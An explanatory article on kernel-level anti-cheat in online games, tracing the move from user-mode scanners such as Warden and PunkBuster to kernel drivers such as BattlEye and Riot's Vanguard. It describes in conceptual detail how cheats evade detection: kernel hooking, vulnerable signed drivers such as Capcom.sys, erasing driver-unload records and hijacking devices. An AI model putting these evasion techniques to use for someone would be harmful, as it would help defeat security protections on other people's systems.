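# Kernel-level anti-cheat and the limits of protecting software on a machine its user owns

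## Why a game cannot trust the player's computer

Game companies use anti-cheat software to stop players from gaining an unfair advantage in online games with the help of other programs or devices. Kernel anti-cheat places a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and monitors the rest of the machine from there. Fortnite, Apex Legends and Valorant all use it on Windows. Players install it on computers they own, and some of them want it to fail. Their contest with the companies is a long practical test of how far anyone can protect software on a machine that belongs to the attacker. Film studios face the same problem with copy protection, as does a company that wants an AI model to run on hardware in someone else's possession without giving away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

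Two kinds of cheat dominate shooters. A wallhack shows the player opponents who are out of sight, usually as outlines or boxes painted over the walls. Sellers also use the name ESP, for extra-sensory perception, which covers cheats that reveal an opponent's health or weapons as well. An aimbot aims or fires for the player. Older aimbots snapped the view onto a target in an instant; newer ones, according to Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, mostly imitate the way a person aims. Either kind has to find out where the opponents are, and most do so by reading the game's memory. (Pixelbots, which work from the picture on the screen, are the main exception.)

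### What the server can check

In an online shooter, each player's computer runs a client, which reads the mouse and keyboard and draws the picture. A server, usually under the game company's control, keeps the official version of the match. Valve Developer Community's *Source Multiplayer Networking* describes a typical arrangement, used in the engine behind many of Valve's shooters. The client sends samples of the player's key presses and mouse movements, usually in 30 packets a second. The server applies the rules of the game in 15-millisecond steps, called ticks, and by default sends each client about 20 snapshots of the world every second. When a player holds down the forward key, the client reports the key press, and the server calculates the player's new position instead of accepting one from the client.

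Programmers call such a server authoritative, and the design prevents a class of cheats. Bungie's post *Marathon* (2026), about the security of its shooter of the same name, lists teleporting, unlimited ammunition and altered damage among the tricks its servers reject. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a small experiment by Lehtonen that isolates the effect. In a simple guessing game, the client computed the outcome of each battle and reported it to the server, so a cheater could win by changing a single packet. Once the server recomputed the outcome itself, the same change no longer worked.

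Shots are harder to check than movement, because packets take time to travel and a player always aims at where the target stood a moment ago. Valve's documentation rules out the easy solution of letting the client report its own hits, because even with a clean client, a second machine on the route to the server could insert false "hit" messages into the traffic. Instead, the server keeps a record of every player's position over the last second. When a shot arrives, the server subtracts the packet's travel time and the client's display delay from the current time, moves the other players back to where they stood at that instant, and checks whether the shot hit.

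None of this stops a cheat program from making legal moves for the player. An aimbot sends the server a view angle and a trigger press, both of which the rules allow, so the server can only estimate whether a human produced them. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a system that makes this estimate for Counter-Strike 2 from the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view in a short window around each kill. In real matches with 5,486 players, it caught up to 90.7% of cheaters and wrongly flagged 4.1% of honest players. Because few players cheat, the system can flag more honest players than cheaters even at that error rate. If 1 player in 100 cheated, a check of 10,000 would flag about 91 cheaters and about 406 innocent players. The system also marks the suspicious moments for a human reviewer, who seems indispensable with so many false flags.

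### What the client has to know

Wallhacks, by contrast, exploit information that the client holds but its player should not see. Suppose a defender is aiming a rifle at a corner while an opponent runs towards it from the far side. The runner is 20 metres from the corner and moving at an assumed 5 metres a second. In a game without special protection, every snapshot sent to the defender's client includes the runner's position, which the client will soon need when the runner comes into view. Until then, the client draws the wall in front of the runner, so an honest defender sees only the wall.

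But the coordinates are already in the memory of the defender's computer. A wallhack reads them along with the defender's own position and view direction, calculates where the runner would appear on the screen without the wall, and draws a box there. This gives the defender four seconds' warning. The server has no reason to reject any of the packets, because they are all genuine.

The obvious remedy is to send the player's computer less information. Paul Chamberlain, who led the anti-cheat work on Valorant at Riot Games, has described how the studio did this. Riot's older game League of Legends, which players view from above, already had a "fog of war", in which the server withheld an enemy's position until a client had to display it. Chamberlain's first version for Valorant drew a line at every tick from each player's viewpoint to the centre of each opponent. If a wall blocked the line,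 the server stopped sending that player the opponent's position. But a door frame can hide the middle of a body and leave a shoulder showing, so opponents appeared late or stayed invisible. Using ten lines per opponent helped but still missed some cases, and it doubled the time the server needed for each tick.

Two changes made the system usable. Chamberlain stretched the box around each moving opponent by the opponent's speed multiplied by a "look ahead" time, so that the server released a position just before it was needed. This time had to be longer than the expected ping, the time a message takes to reach the server and come back. Riot also divided each map into small cells and calculated in advance which cells could see which others, so the server only had to look up the answer. The system's share of server time fell from 50% in the first prototype to under 2%. Larger games need more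 time for these checks. Facepunch's *Maintenance* (2025), a development post on the survival game Rust, reports some 10,000 visibility checks for 350 players, taking up to 8 milliseconds, about as long as a Valorant server has for an entire tick. Facepunch responded by removing duplicate checks and running the rest in parallel.

Because of network delay, the server has to send an opponent's position shortly before the player should be able to see that opponent, and this look-ahead time exposes information that should still be secret. As deWet and Straily, two of Valorant's technical leads, explain, a client shows its own player's movement without waiting for the server. A player who steps round a corner therefore sees the new view immediately, but the server learns of the step only when the message arrives, and its reply takes as long again. If the server waited until then to send the position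 of someone standing behind the corner, the player would see an empty corner for a full round trip, possibly while being shot.

With a look-ahead of 50 milliseconds, the server starts sending the runner's position 25 centimetres before the corner. That look-ahead is somewhat more than the 35-millisecond ping that Riot aimed to give 70% of its players. The defender's client then briefly holds incoming movement to smooth out irregular arrivals. DeWet and Straily estimate that about three frames pass between arrival and display, or 50 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. A program that reads the memory directly therefore has the runner's position roughly 100 milliseconds before an honest player sees the runner, down from four seconds.

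That tenth of a second is still useful. When Riot set evenly matched, highly skilled players against each other, differences of 20 to 50 milliseconds often decided the fight. Humans take around 247 milliseconds to react, according to Straily in *04*, a Riot Games post to players. A wallhack lets its user start reacting earlier. An aimbot can use more of the interval, and Zhang and colleagues note that cheat makers commonly bundle wallhacks and aimbots.

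The real leak is also larger than the example suggests. Chamberlain's table counts two cells as mutually visible if there is a line of sight between any part of one and any part of the other, and the server keeps sending an opponent's position for a short while after the opponent disappears. If a runner stops just short of the corner, the server has revealed the position of someone who never came into view. Sound adds to the leak. A contributor to *Occlusion checking*, a thread on a Unity game engine forum, points out that a client must play footsteps and gunfire from the right place even when the player can't see who made them.

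Companies can shorten the delays but not eliminate them. *Demystifying the Peeker's Advantage in Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Games* (Michaelides and Bellalta, 2026) simulates the interval in which a player coming around a corner can see a defender without being seen. The interval fell below 100 milliseconds when the client ran at 120 frames per second and the server at 60 ticks per second, but the paper treats the effect as inherent to games of this design.

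How much the remainder matters depends on the game. Riot's Phillip Koskinas writes in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that cheats which read memory from outside the computer have little value in League of Legends, because its client receives little hidden information. In a fast tactical shooter, the fog of war "cannot be 100% opaque". Marathon has both an authoritative server and a fog of war, but Bungie still installs security software in the kernel of the player's machine.

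### The layers beneath the game

Anti-cheat software on a player's computer has to find out what else is running there, and it relies on the layers below it for that information.

Ordinary programs, including the game, run in user mode. Each has its own virtual memory, a private set of addresses that the processor translates into locations in physical memory. One program cannot read another's memory unless the operating system grants it access. The operating system's core, the kernel, runs in kernel mode. It maintains the tables the processor uses for this translation, handles every program's requests and can read every program's memory. Drivers, the software that lets Windows operate devices such as graphics cards, also run in kernel mode and share one address space with the rest of the kernel, so a faulty driver can crash the whole machine. A driver doesn't have to operate a device, and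 both anti-cheat companies and cheat makers write drivers just to get into the kernel.

Software called a hypervisor may run beneath the operating system and control how the hardware appears to it. Data centres use hypervisors to run several operating systems on one machine. Firmware is software stored on the motherboard that runs when the power comes on, prepares the hardware and starts the program that loads Windows. The hardware is beneath all the software and includes whatever the owner plugs in, such as a DMA card that reads physical memory without involving the processor.

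Software on a lower layer can falsify the information that software on a higher layer receives. Rutgers University's *Addendum*, a set of lecture notes on anti-cheat, describes the basic case. An anti-cheat program in user mode requests a list of running programs or the contents of a stretch of memory from Windows. A cheat in the kernel intercepts the request and returns a harmless-looking result, such as a list of programs that omits the cheat. The anti-cheat program has no other source to check the result against. If it moves into the kernel, a hypervisor can deceive it in much the same way by altering the operating system's memory from outside. Code that runs before Windows can change Windows as it loads, so that Windows' defences never start.

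Running at a lower level than the anti-cheat does not automatically make a cheat safe. Koskinas says it is extremely difficult for a cheat maker to run Windows inside a hypervisor without the anti-cheat noticing. Collins and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that games need powerful graphics cards, which standard hardware cannot fully virtualise.

The order in which software loads matters as much as its privilege level. Koskinas calls this the "Who Loads First?" problem. If an anti-cheat driver starts only when the game does, a cheater can load a flawed driver earlier, use it to place a cheat in the kernel, and unload it before the anti-cheat starts. By then, the cheat already controls the kernel.

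### Two aims against an owner who helps the attack

Anti-cheat has two aims. The first is to keep game data secret, so that players cannot learn what the rules hide, as they do with a wallhack. The second is to protect the integrity of play, which an aimbot violates, by ensuring that the actions in a match are the player's own and are carried out by an unaltered game. Companies pursue both aims by blocking cheats and by detecting and banning the people who use them. Bans work better for games than they would for most secrets, because an opponent's position is worthless a few seconds later and a cheater who loses the account the next day has gained little. A ban would be less useful against someone who copies a film or the weights of an AI model, because that person would still have the copy.

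Security researchers call an attacker with physical access to the machine a "man at the end", as opposed to one who intercepts network traffic. Such an attacker can add a device, replace a chip or change the firmware settings. A cheat developer can spend weeks taking a copy of the game apart at home, and the buyers of the finished cheat need none of that skill. The owner also chooses what the machine runs first. Antivirus software has the user's cooperation, but a cheater, according to the Rutgers notes, willingly installs the hostile software and will switch off the system's protections to make it work.

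In practice, many cheaters are weaker than this. Collins and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the typical customer of a cheat seller runs an unaltered copy of Windows, because sellers could hardly distribute a modified one. Under that assumption, the defender has the advantage, because its signed driver runs in the kernel while the cheat starts in user mode. The researchers still found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied. Koskinas describes customers who disable every Windows protection, or start their computers from a stranger's USB stick, to use cheats that let them see through walls, which suggests that the assumption was somewhat generous to the defender.

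The company runs the server, so it can still refuse to let a computer join the match, and the computer's owner cannot take that power away.

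## 2000 to 2019: cheats and anti-cheats move into the Windows kernel

The anti-cheat programs of the early 2000s ran in user mode, with no more privilege than most of the cheats they looked for. One of the earliest was PunkBuster, from Even Balance. According to How-To Geek, it dates from 2000 and was first integrated into a game, Return to Castle Wolfenstein, in 2001. Much like an antivirus program, PunkBuster scanned the computer's memory for known cheats while a player was connected to a protected server, using a list of definitions that it downloaded automatically. According to Even Balance, it also checked the game's integrity and let server administrators take screenshots.

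Tony Ray, the company's president, says in ABC News' *Cheaters Never Prosper* that studios hired a specialist because advanced cheats would otherwise take up the time of their highest-paid programmers. Valve wrote its own scanner, Valve Anti-Cheat, which was released in 2002 and also ran in user mode.

### What Warden searched for

Warden, Blizzard's scanner for World of Warcraft, is better documented publicly than the others because it became evidence in a lawsuit. Michael Donnelly, a player and programmer, sold a bot named Glider that played the game's early levels while its user was away. Blizzard launched Warden in September 2005 and immediately used it to ban most of Glider's users. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes Warden's two parts. The first scanned the computer's memory before the player could connect and refused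 the connection if it found a bot. The second ran from time to time during play, collected portions of the game's code from memory and checked them for patterns matching known bots or cheats.

The security researcher Greg Hoglund analyzed Warden that autumn, and Schneier quotes his findings in *Blizzard Entertainment Uses Spyware to Verify EULA Compliance*. About every 15 seconds, Warden listed the libraries inside the game, read the title of every open window on the computer and opened every running program. It converted each window title into a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and compared it with a list of banned hashes. Hoglund watched Warden read email and website addresses from the window titles and called it spyware. Blizzard replied that it did nothing with the information, according to a BBC report that Information Security News reposted.

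Two years later, On Warden (2007), a blog about the program, counted roughly a dozen kinds of scan. Blizzard's server specified which scan to run and what to look for, such as a window with a particular title, and usually received a yes or no. Blizzard could therefore change its searches without updating the game, and a cheat maker could not find a full list of them by studying the client.

Donnelly's first countermeasure was to load Glider only after Warden's opening scan had finished. After this and other changes, Warden detected it only occasionally. Donnelly charged subscribers another five dollars a month for extra protection from detection, and by September 2008 the company had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million. He explained his business strategy in a November 2005 email that Callahan quotes. Blizzard had limited staff for development and testing, so he aimed to make every change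 to its detection code expensive and risky. Blizzard had to avoid banning innocent customers or causing crashes for them, while Glider could fail occasionally and still sell.

### How a kernel driver falsifies the answers

Warden relied on information from Windows to scan other programs, and in the same autumn Sony accidentally gave cheaters a way to falsify that information. *Inside Sony's rootkit* (Russinovich, 2005) describes how a Sony CD had installed a hidden driver as part of its copy protection. Security researchers use the term "rootkit" for software that hides itself or other programs from a machine's users.

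The driver worked by changing a table in the kernel. When a program requests a list of running programs, it places the number of the relevant kernel function in a processor register and switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel looks up that number in a table of addresses and jumps to the address it finds. Sony's driver had replaced several of those addresses with addresses of its own functions, a technique called hooking. For the list of programs, the replacement function got the full list from the original function, deleted every name that began with "$sys$" and returned the rest.

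Sony's driver also hid other people's files if their names began with "$sys$". A World of Warcraft player with the driver installed could keep a cheat off the lists that Warden received by renaming it to begin with "$sys$", without writing any kernel code. Engadget's *Sony's DRM aids cheating in World of Warcraft* (2005) reported on 7 November that players were doing this. Other cheaters wrote their own kernel code. The abstract of a talk by Hoglund, on Digital Podcast, describes them adding rootkits to their bots. Some tools for defeating copy protection also used hooking. Microsoft's *Using Rootkits to Defeat Digital Rights Management* examines Alcohol, a program that imitates a disc drive, and finds that it hooked kernel functions in the same way, apparently so that a game could not distinguish the imitation from a real drive.

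User-mode scanners can miss cheats even when nobody tampers with the kernel. According to Demirkapi's *Insecure by Design, Weaponizing Windows against User-Mode Anti-Cheats*, a program without special privileges can read files open to ordinary users, list the windows in the current login session, and get summary data about running programs and loaded drivers. It can't open a program that runs with administrator rights, so it has to inspect that program's file on disk. Demirkapi got well-known cheat tools past several leading scanners by restricting access to those files and running the tools from a second Windows account. All the user-mode anti-cheats in the test also allowed a Windows developer setting that accepts home-made drivers. Anyone who used that setting could put a cheat in the kernel without exploiting a flaw.

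An anti-cheat with its own driver has a second source of information because it can inspect the kernel's records directly. But Microsoft had made hooking dangerous on 64-bit Windows, where a feature called PatchGuard watches the function table and other sensitive structures and crashes the system if it detects a change. Antivirus companies had also relied on hooks, so Microsoft gave them an approved replacement called callbacks. A driver registers one of its functions with the kernel, which calls it whenever a certain event occurs. Anti-cheat companies adopted the same mechanism. The developer Adrián Díaza, quoted in OSnews' *How kernel anti-cheats work*, remarks that these callbacks "were designed for legitimate security products".

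### The parts of BattlEye

BattlEye, a German anti-cheat that game publishers license, shows how the pieces fit together. The reverse engineers who publish as secret club described its workings in 2019 and divided it into four parts:

- **The driver**, BEDaisy, runs in kernel mode. It registers callbacks, and it filters access to files so that cheaters cannot modify the game.
- **The system service**, BEService, runs in the background on the player's computer and carries messages between the other parts and the company's server.
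- **The game module**, BEClient, is a library that sits inside the game's own process and performs most of the detection.
- **The server**, BEServer, collects reports and takes action against cheaters.

Much of the detection code is not in the installed files. The server appears to send it to the service during play, and the service passes it to the module inside the game, which runs it from memory. BattlEye can therefore change its checks at short notice, as Blizzard could with Warden, but this slows cheat developers only a little. secret club captured the code by searching the game's memory for instructions that belonged to no known file, which is also one of the main ways BattlEye searches for cheats.

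### One blocked attempt to read the game's memory

Suppose a player starts a game protected by BattlEye, then runs a wallhack in user mode to read the other players' coordinates. Windows lets one program read another's memory only through a handle, a number that refers to the target program and a fixed set of permissions.

1. The wallhack requests a handle to the game from Windows, with permission to read its memory.
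2. Before creating the handle, the kernel calls the functions that drivers have registered for this event. BattlEye's function receives the identity of the target and the list of requested permissions, and it can look up which program made the request.
3. The target is the game, and the wallhack has no legitimate reason to read it. The driver deletes the read permission from the request. Windows allows a driver to remove permissions at this point but not to add any.
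4. The kernel creates the handle with whatever permissions remain. The wallhack receives a valid handle and no error message.
5. The wallhack uses the handle to request the bytes at a certain address. The kernel finds no read permission attached to the handle and refuses.

The callback covers only handles that programs open after the driver has registered it. BattlEye therefore also looks for programs that already hold a handle with read and write access to the game, and sends their names, locations and file sizes to its server.

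Some parts of Windows need such access, and cheat makers have tried to use it. secret club gives the example of LSASS, the Windows service that handles logins, which has access to any program that connects to the internet. Cheats had used LSASS to carry out memory operations. BattlEye responded by removing the read and write permissions from LSASS's handle too, and by redirecting the service's memory requests to the driver. The driver lets legitimate requests through and deliberately crashes the machine if it classifies a request as illegitimate.

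This procedure fails against a cheat in the kernel. A driver can read the game's memory without requesting a handle, so the kernel never calls BattlEye's function.

### Callbacks, scans and hashes

Windows offers drivers similar callbacks for other events. One runs when a program starts and lets the driver block it. Another reports each new thread, a sequence of instructions that the processor runs within a program. An outside program that starts a thread inside the game may be injecting a cheat. A third callback reports when Windows loads a module, a file of executable code, into a program or the kernel. It gives the driver the file's name and location in memory, and the driver can examine it there.

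A cheat can avoid that last callback by copying its code directly into the game's memory instead of having Windows load it from a file. Code in a normal program comes from files that Windows has loaded and listed, so executable memory that corresponds to no file is a sign of copied code. BattlEye's module scans the game's entire address space for such regions and reports nearly all of them, with exceptions for a few address ranges.

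BattlEye searches the same memory for fragments of known cheats. secret club found 28 patterns built into the code, and the server could send more. Some were names, such as "PlayerESPColor" and "Skullhack". One was a template for the caption a wallhack draws next to each opponent, showing their health and distance. BattlEye can find a cheat this way only after obtaining a copy, and the cheat maker can rename a label in minutes.

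The pattern search also left out most of the modules that Windows had loaded properly, so a cheat could hide by overwriting the code of a harmless one. Hashing exposes this kind of change. The anti-cheat computes a hash of a module's code as the developer shipped it, computes another from the code in memory, and compares the two. If a cheat has replaced even one instruction, perhaps to divert the game's drawing routine to its own, the hashes differ. (The anti-cheat first has to allow for addresses that Windows fills in when it loads the module.)

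The comparison doesn't work for some modules because they are compressed on disk and unpack themselves in memory, so the two copies never match. secret club singled these modules out as good hiding places. BattlEye had added a check for only one such library, part of the compression program 7-Zip, after cheaters used it to evade the other scans.

A more basic limit is that hashing detects only changes to the game, so it misses a wallhack that only reads memory. To find one, the anti-cheat must detect it gaining access to that memory or recognise the wallhack itself.

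Several of BattlEye's other checks look for signs of interference with the anti-cheat. The module counts the open windows and sends a report if it finds fewer than two, because a normal Windows desktop has more, so a cheat may be filtering the list. It also pauses for one second and reports the machine if the pause lasted 1.2 seconds or longer. These tests can catch a carelessly written cheat, but they run in user mode, inside the game, and assume that the information Windows gives them is correct. secret club noted that the check of running programs did not handle errors, so a cheat could disable it by making the request fail.

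The broad searches can also affect honest players. BattlEye reported anyone whose computer was connected to certain internet addresses that a cheat seller used. secret club pointed out that the addresses belonged to a shared hosting service and could pass to an unrelated company. A year later, secret club (2020) found that BattlEye listed the drivers on a player's machine and their certificates, and uploaded the complete file of any driver that matched a filter of suspicious words. One word was "Callback", which is common in legitimate drivers that monitor events.

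### Driver signing and two ways around it

To escape these checks by moving into the kernel, a cheat maker has to get Windows to load a driver. In 2005 this was easy. Russinovich found that Windows checked for signatures only when it installed drivers through its automatic system for new devices, so Sony's unsigned driver loaded without a warning. Starting with Vista, 64-bit Windows required a valid signature on every driver in normal operation.

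A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A trusted authority issues an accompanying certificate that identifies the holder. Windows can use the two to verify that a driver comes from the named company and that nobody has altered it since the company signed it. This check does not establish that the driver is safe.

Cheat makers can get past the check by buying a certificate, which Koskinas prices at about $600 a year. The certificate authority demands proof of identity and company papers, so they usually steal someone's identity. This makes for a poor product because every customer's machine carries the same certificate, and an anti-cheat company that identifies it can ban all the customers together.

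The other way, the vulnerable-driver attack, uses a legitimate company's driver. Drivers accept requests from ordinary programs, since a keyboard utility, for example, has to be able to change the keyboard's lighting. Some drivers accept far more powerful requests than they need, such as writing to any address in memory, and do not check who sent them. The cheater loads one of these drivers, and Windows accepts its valid signature. A small program then sends the driver requests that place the cheat's code in kernel memory and start it. Windows never checks the cheat for a signature, because the cheat was not loaded as a driver. Once the cheat is running, the program can unload the flawed driver.

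### Capcom's driver

The most notorious example came from Capcom, which was trying to stop cheating. In September 2016 it released an update to Street Fighter V that contained a new character and a driver called Capcom.sys. Capcom described the driver as an "anti-crack solution" that would keep players from altering the game or giving themselves in-game currency. Players had to approve the driver each time they started the game.

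The Register's *Double KO! Capcom's Street Fighter V installs hidden rootkit on PCs* (2016) describes a driver that let any program on the computer, not just Street Fighter V, run code in kernel mode. Modern processors have a protection called SMEP that stops the kernel from executing code in an ordinary program's memory. Without it, an attacker who tricked the kernel into jumping to the wrong address could run any code there with full privileges. Capcom's driver accepted an address from a program, switched SMEP off, ran the code at that address in kernel mode and switched SMEP on again.

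Securelist's *A vulnerable driver*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, concludes that the design was deliberate, because the driver contains code for switching SMEP off and on. The game was meant to run its anti-cheat routines in the kernel this way, but nobody had added a check on who was calling the driver. Kaspersky also found a driver in Bandai Namco's game Mobile Suit Gundam Online, with a sample dating from November 2015, that was almost identical apart from the signatures and a few encoded names. Kaspersky believed that both drivers came from the same source code.

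Both companies reacted quickly. GameGrin's *Capcom Accidentally Compromised PCs Belonging to Street Fighter V Players* (2016) reports that Capcom's corrected update went live on 24 September, a day after the discovery became public. Bandai Namco removed its driver three days after Kaspersky contacted the company. But a driver keeps its signature after it is removed from a game, so anyone who had a copy of Capcom.sys could load it on a computer that had never had Street Fighter V on it. Kaspersky soon found malware that used it. Windows also still accepted Bandai Namco's driver, even though its certificate had expired more than three years earlier.

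Capcom's driver remained exploitable for years. Rapid7, a security company whose testing software includes a module for exploiting the driver, says the method worked on Windows 7 through build 22000.194 of Windows 11. Microsoft released that build in October 2021, five years after Capcom withdrew the driver. Later builds contain a list that stops it from loading.

### Traces in the kernel's records

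A cheater can unload the flawed driver after a few seconds, but Windows keeps a record of it. The kernel lists the last 50 drivers to be unloaded, which helps engineers explain crashes caused by a driver that is no longer loaded. It also keeps a cache of the names and build dates of drivers it has loaded since the machine started. An anti-cheat driver can read both and compare the entries with known flawed drivers.

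Cheat makers learned to erase their entries, since code in the kernel can change these records as well as read them. But if a driver appears in one record and not another, or the list of unloaded drivers has a gap in the middle, someone has probably edited the records.

The cheat's code is harder to remove because it has to stay in memory to work. It sits in kernel memory that doesn't belong to any driver on Windows' list, much as code injected into a game doesn't belong to any file. An anti-cheat can search for such executable memory, or interrupt the processor at random moments and check which driver the current instruction belongs to. If it doesn't belong to any, something has put code into the kernel without loading it as a normal driver.

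A cheat also needs a way to pass what it reads in the kernel to the program that draws boxes on the screen. A normal driver creates a named device for this, but any anti-cheat can see that device, so some cheats take over an existing driver's device. secret club found that BattlEye tested two obscure Windows devices, Beep and Null, for signs of such a takeover.

### Why blocklists leave hundreds of drivers in use

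Keeping a flawed driver out is better than finding its traces afterwards, and the obvious way to do so is with a blocklist, a list of drivers that the system refuses to load even though their signatures are valid. Microsoft maintains one for Windows, and anti-cheat companies maintain their own. Independent researchers also publish catalogues of flawed drivers. splintersfury notes in *Capcom.sys* that one of these, LOLDrivers, includes Capcom's driver. Such catalogues help defenders fill their blocklists, and presumably help cheat makers find drivers that aren't yet blocked.

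Microsoft could block Capcom's driver without breaking anybody's computer because nothing depended on it once Capcom had removed it from the game. Most flawed drivers, however, operate a device that somebody still uses. If the manufacturer is still in business, it can sign and distribute a corrected version, then have the old certificate revoked. Koskinas gives the example of an illuminated keyboard whose manufacturer no longer exists. Nobody can produce a new signed driver for it, so its owner would have to give up the keyboard if Microsoft blocked the old one. According to Koskinas, cheaters have hundreds of flawed drivers to choose from, and Microsoft could not block many of them completely without substantial harm to customers.

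An anti-cheat company has more freedom than Microsoft here, because it can refuse to start the game while a keyboard's flawed driver is loaded and leave the keyboard working the rest of the time. That still annoys honest players who own the keyboard. Koskinas says that nearly a third of what Riot's anti-cheat, Vanguard, does is police vulnerable drivers while trying to spare the people who use them innocently. The blocklist also has to keep growing, because a cheat maker needs only one vulnerable driver that isn't on it.

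Guarding the ways into the kernel has one advantage over searching for individual cheats, which is that there are far fewer ways in than there are cheats. Koskinas reports that AI coding tools have produced more cheats than ever, many of them unique to a single user. A list of text fragments like BattlEye's is little use against those, but they still have to get into the kernel.

### Equal privilege

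Once both programs are in the kernel, each can read and change the other's memory. For example, BattlEye's handle callback depends on an entry in a list that the kernel keeps. A cheat driver can delete the entry, so the kernel stops calling BattlEye's function and user-mode programs can read the game again. The anti-cheat can test for this by opening a handle to the game and checking whether the callback removes the read permission. If the cheat maker learns of the test, the cheat's next version can recognise the anti-cheat's request and remove the permission only for that request. The anti-cheat can then compare the kernel's code with a clean copy, but the cheat can also alter the code that makes the comparison.

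No check ends this sequence, because each side can reach any part of the kernel that the other uses. In practice, the outcome depends on which side knows more about the other's current version. A cheat maker can install every anti-cheat update on a test machine and adjust the cheat until it is no longer detected. The anti-cheat company can buy the cheat and study it in the same way. It can also keep some of its rules on the server, where cheat makers can't inspect them, and delay bans so that nobody can tell which check caught the cheat. But the company also has to avoid crashing or banning honest players on millions of differently equipped machines, which is the weakness Donnelly identified in 2005.

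Riot's figures suggest that moving its anti-cheat into the kernel curbed the older kind of cheat, which loads a library into the game. According to Koskinas, such cheats now appear in fewer than about 10% of the matches with a cheater in Riot's PC games. Vanguard's driver either blocks them or finds them quickly. Kernel cheats remain the most popular kind, partly because the alternatives usually require buying extra hardware.

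Whichever loads first, the cheat or the anti-cheat, can still have an advantage, which Koskinas describes as the "Who Loads First?" problem. Riot therefore set Vanguard's driver to start with Windows when it released Vanguard in 2020.

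## 2020 to 2024: starting before the cheat, and cheats that start earlier still

Early in 2020, Riot Games told players in */dev/null* that some of its coming games would install a kernel driver. Many cheats already ran in the kernel, while Riot's anti-cheat still ran in user mode. The first of these games was Valorant, with an anti-cheat called Vanguard. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat already had kernel drivers, but Vanguard's was unusual because it started with Windows instead of with the game.

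*A message about Vanguard from our security privacy teams* (Hymes, Hillick and colleagues, 2020) divides Vanguard into three parts. A client in user mode looks for cheats while the game is running. The driver lets the client check the computer's memory and confirm that nobody has tampered with the client. Riot's online platform supplies the client with its detection rules, and nobody can play without a connection to it.

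### Ten minutes before the game

Suppose a cheater turns on a computer at 18:00, loads a flawed driver at 18:05 and starts the game at 18:10. Riot already knows about this driver.

| Time | Anti-cheat driver that starts with the game | Vanguard's driver, which starts with Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Windows starts. No anti-cheat is running. | Windows starts, and so does Vanguard's driver, which has a list of drivers to block. |
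| 18:05 | The cheater loads the flawed driver. Windows accepts its signature. | The cheater tries to load the flawed driver. Vanguard finds it on the list and blocks it. |
| 18:06 | A small program uses the flawed driver to put a cheat in the kernel, then unloads the driver. | The cheater shuts Vanguard down and tries again. This time the cheat gets into the kernel. |
| 18:10 | The game and the anti-cheat start. The cheat already controls what the anti-cheat can see. | The game starts, but Vanguard's driver is missing. The player cannot join a match without restarting the computer. |

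If Vanguard's driver has run without a break since Windows started, no driver on the list has loaded in that time, so Vanguard does not have to find the cheat at 18:10. secret club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) compares this to a parcel. The recipient can't tell whether someone opened it on the way, so the only sure method is to watch it from the moment it is packed.

Riot has described what happens at 18:05 in two ways. In 2024, it said that Vanguard prevents the flawed driver from loading. In June 2026, Koskinas wrote that Vanguard unloads itself when such a driver appears, because the system is then no longer secure. Either way, the cheater can't use the flawed driver and play the game at the same time, and needs a restart to switch between them.

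Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, a series of posts for League of Legends players, says Vanguard blocks flawed drivers, drivers that cheat makers signed while posing as a legitimate company, and old drivers whose signatures lack a timestamp. The old drivers cause honest players the most trouble. Cheat makers have stolen many of the certificates behind these signatures. If the original companies revoked them, everything they had ever signed would stop working for every customer, so Vanguard blocks these drivers only while it is active.

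The list works without an internet connection, but a flawed driver missing from it would still load at 18:05. Vanguard would then have to find the cheat in the kernel, though it would already be running when the cheat arrived.

A driver that starts with Windows can also trap the computer in a crash loop. If it crashes the computer during startup, the computer restarts, loads the driver again and crashes again. Vanguard's driver therefore records its progress in a small file, writing "launching" when it begins and "launched" once it has started successfully. If the file contains anything other than "launched" at the next startup, the driver exits and stays off until the player updates or reinstalls it. The driver also contains only fixed code and saves no settings between sessions. Some antivirus drivers save downloaded settings, so a bad update can crash the computer at every startup before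 a corrected one arrives.

### The dispute of April 2020

Valorant's closed test began in April 2020, and players soon noticed a kernel driver running when the game was closed. Some thought this was a mistake, but PC Gamer's *Valorant's always-on anti-cheat system is 'an important tool'* reports that Riot's Paul Chamberlain confirmed it was intentional. One player quoted in HotHardware's *Valorant Dev Riot Games Responds To Anger Over Invasive Vanguard Anti-Cheat System* was "TOTALLY fine" with anti-cheat software but did not want it running outside the game. This player had started renaming the driver's file to keep it from loading, then changing the name back and restarting the computer each time they wanted to play.

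Other players worried about what the driver could do. One, in a Reddit post quoted by secret club, imagined hackers taking over Riot's servers and using Vanguard to take over a million computers, with all their saved passwords. A critic in Ars Technica's *Ring 0 of fire* warned more generally of the risks such a driver poses to a computer.

Riot replied that the driver gave it no new ability to spy on anyone. An ordinary program in user mode can already read a player's documents, and the driver itself collected nothing and sent nothing to Riot. The client, which ran only with the game, did all the scanning for cheats. secret club agreed that a program does not need a driver to steal bank details or record keystrokes, and noted that nearly all spyware runs in user mode. The article's author did not work for Riot but disclosed having taken part in its bug bounty programme.

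This answers the privacy concern better than the security one. A driver adds little to what a dishonest company could learn about its customers. But a mistake in a driver can open the kernel to every other program on the computer, as Capcom's did in 2016, and a driver that runs all day is exposed for longer than one that runs only during play. Each additional driver adds to the risk, even though, as secret club correctly answered, hackers could also break into Microsoft or any other company whose software people install. Hymes and colleagues addressed the risk more directly by saying that outside experts had reviewed Vanguard and by offering researchers higher rewards for finding flaws in it than Riot paid for its other software.

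By 28 April, Riot had given players a way to switch Vanguard off, according to TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off* (2020). Doing so put the computer into an "untrusted mode" until the next restart, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valorant now letting players turn off its anti-cheat when not playing*. Players could now do with a click what the player on Reddit had done by renaming a file, but the rule in the timeline's last row did not change.

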